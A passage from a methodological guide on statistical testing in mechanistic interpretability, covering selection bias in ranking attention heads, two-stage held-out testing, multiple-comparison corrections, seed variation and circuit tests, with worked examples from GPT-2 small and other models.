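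When heads differ in their true effects, the top-ranked heads keep some of their advantage on new prompts. If the true effects and the noise are both normally distributed, a head's expected distance from the mean on new prompts is its distance on the old ones multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the top heads lose half of their advantage on average.

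Correcting for all 144 heads accounts for selection in the p-values, but the measured effects of the selected heads are still inflated. A head with a true effect of 3 standard errors passes the Bonferroni threshold of 3.39 about 35% of the time. When it does, its measured effect averages 4.1 standard errors, about a third too high.

### A test that cannot fail

Selection does the most harm when a researcher picks the top heads and then tests whether they score higher than random heads on the same data. There are

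$$\binom{144}{4} = 17{,}178{,}876$$

ways to choose four heads from 144. If there are no ties, the top four have a higher average than any other group, so the exact p-value is about 1 in 17 million. It would be the same for 144 numbers from a random number generator. With 10,000 random groups, the chance that any of them is the top four is about 0.06%, so the estimated p-value is almost always 1/10,001.

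*The Anxiety of Influence*, the study of heads that detect repeated tokens, contains a test of this kind. Its main score, selectivity, is a head's attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by its attention from a new word to a random earlier position. Four heads of GPT-2 small passed the study's cut-offs, with selectivities from 51 to 146. The study then compared their average selectivity with that of 10,000 random groups of four heads, found no group that matched it, and reported p < 0.0001. This result was almost certain, because the four heads have the four highest selectivities in the model. The study also reports p < 10⁻⁷ from a rank test between these four heads and the other 140, which reflects the 1 in 17 million chance of drawing the top four heads at random.

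The main finding does not depend on these two tests. The fifth-highest selectivity is only 2.7, and the circular tests did not require such a gap between the fourth and fifth heads. The standardised difference between the four heads and the rest is 12.5, whereas picking the top four of 144 from normal noise would give about 2.5. The study also tested each head against its own baseline with a Bonferroni correction for all 144, and the four heads passed easily. A randomly initialised model had no such heads. On natural text, which was not used to select the heads, their selectivities were still between 15 and 54.

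The circular test did not identify the one mistakenly selected head. A follow-up experiment fixed the text length at 200 tokens and varied the number of different tokens. Head 0 of layer 3 responded to every new token as if it had appeared before, just as ordinary control heads did, so the study dropped it from the list. Another head, in layer 1, wrongly responded to 63% of new tokens when the text contained 5 different tokens, and to all of them when it contained 50 or more. The study kept this head as a detector with a very small capacity, but in longer texts it does no better on this test than the control heads.

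Choosing the four heads on half of the sentences and computing their selectivity on the other half would have made the random-group test valid. Another solution is to repeat the selection in every null draw. *Gathered, Not Admitted* trained probes to identify which of 20 languages a passage was in and chose the layer by a fixed rule. When the labels were shuffled and the layer was chosen by the same rule, the probes had an accuracy of 0.090, compared with 0.05 for guessing. With the real labels, their accuracy was between 0.575 and 0.808, depending on the question that followed the passage.

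### Testing in two stages

Two-stage testing uses one half of the data to choose heads and the other half to test them.

1. Split the prompts before scoring anything. Keep prompts that share a template or a source text on the same side, or the second half will repeat the quirks of the first.
2. Score every head on the first half and choose a fixed number to carry forward.
3. Write down the chosen heads, the score, the baseline and the correction.
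4. Score the chosen heads and their matched controls on the second half, and compute the p-values from those scores alone.
5. Correct for the number of heads carried forward, and report their effects on the second half.

The correction no longer has to cover all 144 heads, because the test does not use the data used to select the heads. The test therefore needs far fewer random draws. The table gives the minimum number for a single discovery at 0.05.

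| Tests in the second stage | Draws per test | Draws in total |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 heads | 2,879 | 414,576 |
| 10 heads | 199 | 1,990 |
| 5 heads | 99 | 495 |
| 1 set of heads | 19 | 19 |

The disadvantage of using two stages is that each has only half of the data. A Bonferroni correction over all 144 heads finds a head with a true effect of 3 standard errors 35% of the time. On half of the data, that effect is only 2.1 standard errors. The head reaches the top 10 in the first stage about 73% of the time, and when it does, it passes the second stage about 32% of the time, so the two-stage procedure finds it in only 24% of studies. When draws take little compute, as with label shuffles, it is better to test every head on all the data and use a separate set of prompts only to estimate the effects. Two stages are better when each draw requires running the model again. With 10,000 draws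 in total, a researcher could run 69 for each of 144 heads, but BH at 0.05 could then select no heads unless it selected at least 42. The same total allows 1,000 draws for each of ten heads.

### An audit of GPT-2 small

Huang applied the two-stage procedure to GPT-2 small, after finding that an existing program for ablating heads did not ablate them. In each layer, the outputs of the 12 heads sit side by side in a list of 768 numbers, 64 per head. A matrix called the output projection then mixes them into the layer's output, which also has 768 numbers. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before the projection removes that head. The program instead zeroed 64 numbers after the projection, where each number combines contributions from all 12 heads.

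On the copying task, the faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated scores for the 144 heads, with a correlation of 0.057, and had none of their top five heads in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

None of the statistical methods for controlling false discoveries would have caught this error. The faulty program removes the same slice of the layer's output every time, so its ranking could be just as repeatable on new prompts as the correct program's, and its top five might well have beaten random sets. Huang guarded against the error with automatic checks that run before the analysis. They confirm that the intervention changes exactly the chosen head's numbers and that switching the intervention off restores the original output.

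Huang used the log-probability of the correct answer as the score for both tasks, copying and simple addition, because accuracy could miss the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, so removing a head could make the model less confident without changing its accuracy. The model got every addition problem wrong, so its accuracy on that task could not fall any further.

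The five heads that ranked highest on 100 copying prompts had an average effect of 0.412 nats on another 100 (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). This was larger than the effect of any of the 1,000 random sets. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. Their effect was also larger than that of any of the 1,000 layer-matched sets, which averaged 0.051 nats, so p = 0.001 against both kinds of control.

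The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.974 over all 144 heads, so the ranking contains very little noise and selection can hardly have inflated the top scores. With a ranking this stable, the top five heads were almost certain to beat random sets on the second half, whatever made their scores high. The p-value of 0.001 rules out a ranking that is only noise, but heads that disrupt the model on any task would also pass this test.

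Huang tested this by subtracting each set's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five heads and 0.011 for the average random set (p = 0.078). By subtraction, removing the heads worsened addition by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as it worsened copying. After committing to report the result, she ran the analysis once more with 500 prompts per task. The five-head set again had a larger effect than both kinds of control (p = 0.001), but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

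Committing to a single larger run made the second result informative. In DistilGPT2, the difference between tasks was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so the selected heads seem to matter more for copying. In GPT-2 small, the five heads have a repeatable effect on copying, but there is no good evidence that the effect is specific to copying.

Huang split the prompts in half only once. The 500-prompt analysis took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, so repeating it with other splits would have taken little time. All her copying prompts also have the same form and use words from one pool, so the second half tests whether the result holds for other words but not for other kinds of copying.

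### Fixing the steps in advance

With larger models, researchers often screen the heads with a score that takes little compute before ablating any. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) did this for the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts listed three letter-colour pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeated one of the letters. The score was the model's margin for the right colour over the other two.

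Erramilli fixed the steps beforehand and used separate prompts at each stage. He ranked all the heads by how much more attention they paid to the right colour than to the others, ablated the top 32 one at a time, and kept eight, with at most two per layer. Finally, he compared the eight as a group with eight control heads on 256 new prompts. Each control came from the same layer as the selected head it was matched with and was similar in attention and output size. Removing the selected heads reduced the margin by 3.454, compared with 0.170 for the controls.

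The experiment used only one set of controls, so the reported 95% interval for the difference, 3.053 to 3.520, covers variation between prompts but not between control sets. The gap is twentyfold, so another matched set would be unlikely to change the conclusion. The screening by attention is a bigger limitation because it misses any head that supports the right answer without attending to it.

An earlier version of the experiment required the model to pick the right colour out of the three in 95% of prompts. The model scored 92.97%, and Erramilli stopped before looking at any results for individual heads. The new version kept only prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. This is legitimate because he made the change before seeing which heads it would favour, but it limits the claim to such prompts. On unfiltered prompts, the right colour was the model's top prediction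 for the next token only 24% of the time.

### Seventy-two tests on twelve heads

When the test set is large, statistical significance is weak evidence that a component is important. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They studied AION-1, a model that can predict a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from its brightness and an image. They removed each of the 12 heads in the first layer and measured the change in R², the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions explain. They did this for the full test set of 13,551 galaxies and for five groups with different amounts of dust, for a total of 72 tests.

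To compute p-values, they resampled the galaxies 10,000 times and doubled the share of resamples in which the effect had the opposite sign, with a minimum of 0.0001. After a Holm correction for all 72 tests, the smallest possible p-value was 0.007. Head 3 had this p-value in all six sets of galaxies, and no other head was significant in all six. Adding one to the counts before doubling would raise the corrected value to 0.014, which is still below 0.05.

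Four other heads were also significant on the full test set. Removing Head 3 lowered R² by 0.052, while the largest effect among these four was 0.003 and the effect of one of them, Head 10, was 0.00003. The correction worked properly, because removing Head 10 probably does change the predictions slightly, but the change is too small to make that head important.

The researchers originally used the test galaxies to decide when to stop training the part of the model that predicts redshift. To rule out bias from this, they retrained that part using separate data for the decision, then repeated this with a different split of the galaxies. Head 3 ranked first both times, with effects of 0.050 and 0.053. All of these repeats used the same pretrained encoder, so they support a claim about Head 3 of this model but don't show what other models would learn.

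Ranking the heads by probe accuracy would have selected head 1 instead, because it gave the best probes for seven of eight galaxy properties. But removing head 1 lowered R² by only 0.0005. Similarly, some significant directions in the capitulation study had no clear effect on the model's answers.

### What a new seed should repeat

Rerunning an experiment with a new seed is a useful check only if the rerun repeats every step that involves a random choice, including the selection of heads. If a researcher chooses five heads once and then tests them with ten seeds, the results show how noisy the test is, but not whether another run would have chosen the same five heads.

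How to interpret runs with different seeds also depends on what the seed changes. If it changes only the null draws, the runs are one test with more draws, so the researcher should add up the counts and compute a single p-value. Five runs of 999 draws give B = 4,995. If the seed redraws the split or the pairing of prompts, each run is a new test, but the tests aren't independent because they share the same pool of prompts, and a peculiarity of that pool can affect all of them.

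When the seed changes the model's initial weights, training produces different heads. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 7 of layer 5 in one model need not correspond to head 7 of layer 5 in another. Retraining supports claims such as "models trained this way develop heads that copy", but the researcher has to run the whole ranking and the held-out test in each model.

### Four pairings, four lists

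*Gathered, Not Admitted* measured how much a ranking can change with the choice of random seed, which few papers mention. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B tracks objects as they swap places. The study replaced a component's output with its output from another prompt, the donor, and measured how far the model's internal state moved towards the donor's answer. The seed decides which prompt gets which donor.

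Applying BH at 0.05 to 42 components gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 discoveries in four pairings. Fourteen components passed in all four pairings, and twelve more passed in some but not all. A paper based on a single pairing would have reported 7% to 64% more components than the fourteen stable ones, and readers could not have told which of the reported components were unstable.

Ten of the twelve unstable components were individual heads in layer 39, with positive or negative effects of 0.001 to 0.005. The whole layer's output had an effect of 0.035 to 0.051. One head that the study had named in advance passed all four times, with about a fifth of the whole layer's effect. Whole layers and whole attention blocks were stable.

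An unstable component may still have a real effect. The twelve unstable heads passed in an average of 1.8 of the four pairings, which is what we would expect from heads with small real effects that each test detects about half of the time. It is safer to conclude that one pairing is too little evidence to judge any individual head with an effect this small.

### What an intersection guarantees

Keeping only the components that pass with every seed protects against some errors. These components are on each seed's list, so they cannot include more false discoveries than any single list does. If each list has at most a 5% chance of containing a false discovery, so does the shared set.

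Keeping only the heads that pass with every seed can raise the false discovery rate, because it can remove real discoveries faster than false ones. Suppose that 38 heads have modest effects, that each passes half the time, independently across seeds, and that each seed's list also includes one false head on average. Each list then contains about 19 of the 38 heads and is about 5% false. Only about 2.4 of the 38 pass with all four seeds. If the same false heads pass every time because the seeds share the same prompts, the intersection is roughly 30% false. This is an extreme case, but changing the seed does not remove false discoveries caused by a poorly chosen baseline.

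Intersections also miss many real effects. A head that passes 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing with all four independent seeds, and the chance falls with every seed added. Keeping heads that appear in at least half of the lists misses fewer real effects. The number of false heads kept is at most twice the average number per list, because each one must appear in at least half of the lists. When comparing only two lists, the researcher should work out how many heads the lists would share by chance, as Ha and colleagues did for their video models.

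### Combining p-values across seeds

A better approach is to combine each head's p-values before applying any threshold. If each of K seeds gives a valid p-value for a head, twice the average of those p-values is also a valid p-value, however strongly they depend on one another. For example, if four seeds give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021 and 0.035, the average is 0.018 and the combined p-value is 0.036.

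The proof is short. Pick a threshold t and define f(x) as 2 − 2x/t, or zero where that is negative. This function is at least 1 whenever x is at most t/2. It is also convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Writing p̄ for the average p-value,

$$P\left(\bar p \le \tfrac{t}{2}\right) \le \mathbb{E}[f(\bar p)] \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[f(p_k)] \le \int_0^t \left(2 - \frac{2x}{t}\right)dx = t.$$

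The last inequality holds because a valid p-value is small no more often than a uniformly distributed one.

Without the factor of two, the average is not a valid p-value, because it can fall below 0.05 up to 10% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and p-values from different seeds on the same prompts are not independent.

A single large p-value can dominate the average. If the fourth seed in the example had given 0.40 instead of 0.035, the combined p-value would have been 0.22. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of seeds is also valid and gives 0.016 in both cases, but the result can depend entirely on one seed. The researcher has to choose the rule before seeing the results. The largest of the four p-values is the right one for the stronger claim that a head matters with every seed.

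The rule gives 0.078 + 0.274, or about 0.35, for Huang's two tests of task-specificity in GPT-2 small. The larger run is better evidence than the combination, but neither is close to significant.

The combined p-values then go into Holm or BY, or into BH if positive dependence between the heads is plausible. Doubling the average doubles the smallest possible p-value, to 2/(B + 1). With ten heads, a single discovery at 0.05 therefore needs at least 399 draws per head for each seed, instead of 199.

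### Testing a set and testing its members

A set of heads can beat every random set even if most of its members do nothing. One head with an effect of 2.06 nats and four with none would give the same average as the five heads in the GPT-2 audit.

To show that each of the five heads contributes, the researcher has to test them one by one on the second half of the data. Other heads can serve as the baseline here, although they cannot when all 144 are being tested. If the five selected heads also rank in the top five on the new prompts, their p-values are 1/144, 2/144 and so on up to 5/144. The BH thresholds for five tests at 0.05 are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.05, so all five pass. They can pass because the researcher carried forward fewer than 5% of the heads. With eight heads, none would pass even if they took the top eight places.

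A set of heads can matter even when removing any one of them has no effect. This can happen when two heads do the same job and either can replace the other. Finding no effect from removing a single head is therefore weak evidence that it contributes nothing to the set's effect.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built separate tests for circuits and for their parts. They describe a circuit by its edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Their sufficiency test checks whether the whole circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than a chosen share of random circuits. To show at the 5% level that it beats at least 90% of random circuits, the circuit has to beat 29 out of 29 sampled ones.

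Their minimality test checks whether each edge in the circuit is necessary. To build a null distribution, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, whose edges should be useless, then remove one of the new edges and record how much the performance changes. One of the circuit's own edges is unnecessary if removing it changes the performance no more than removing an added edge does. They apply a Bonferroni correction across all the edges tested.

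They applied this minimality test and two others to six published circuits. The other two check whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, and whether the model loses the ability to do the task when the circuit is removed. Two circuits that their designers had built into the model by hand passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed two, and one for completing documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years passed none. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits made little difference.

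In these three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the test does not reject that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues regard a pass as strong evidence, but its strength depends on the amount of data. With few prompts or few random edges, even a poor circuit can pass, and a stricter multiplicity correction makes passing easier.

Researchers have since questioned whether there is a single correct set to find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic circuit search 75 times on a copying task in five models of different sizes. They ran it three times for each word-frequency condition, such as common or rare words. The circuits had different edges, even when the words were equally common, but they worked about equally well on all kinds of words. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared under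 most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

A circuit that passes every test as a whole may be only one of many that would. An edge missing from one run may be unnecessary, or the search may have kept another edge that does the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

They also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look better than they are. Many studies evaluate a circuit with all of each selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the edges that the search selected. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers should therefore report exactly what a set contained when they tested it.

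### What a report must state

Readers can judge a corrected ranking only if the paper gives them the following:

- The null hypothesis in one sentence, with the baseline that represents it and the pool from which any control heads came.
- The number of draws per test and the formula for the p-value, so that readers can work out the smallest value possible.
- The number of seeds, what each one changed, and the results from all of them.
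- The family of tests, including the scores, layers and cut-offs that the researchers tried and dropped.
- The correction procedure and its level. "Corrected for multiple comparisons" could mean Holm at 0.05 or BH at 0.10.
- The effect size for every component tested, with an interval and the effect of the controls.
- The result on data that played no part in the selection, next to the result on the data that did.

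All of this fits in a short paragraph, as in this invented example:

> We ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability on 200 prompts, then tested the top ten on 200 prompts with different templates. The null hypothesis was that ablating a head has the same effect where the model copies a word as at comparable points elsewhere in the text. For each head we drew 9,999 random sign flips, computed p as (b + 1)/(B + 1), and applied the Holm procedure at 0.05 to the ten tests. Four heads passed. On the new prompts, ablating them lowered the log-probability by 0.18 to 0.64 nats more at the copied word than elsewhere, compared with 0.25 to 0.71 on the ranking prompts. We tried no other scores. We repeated the procedure with four other splits of the templates. Three of the four heads passed every time, and the fourth passed twice. The supplement gives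 the effects and intervals for all ten heads.
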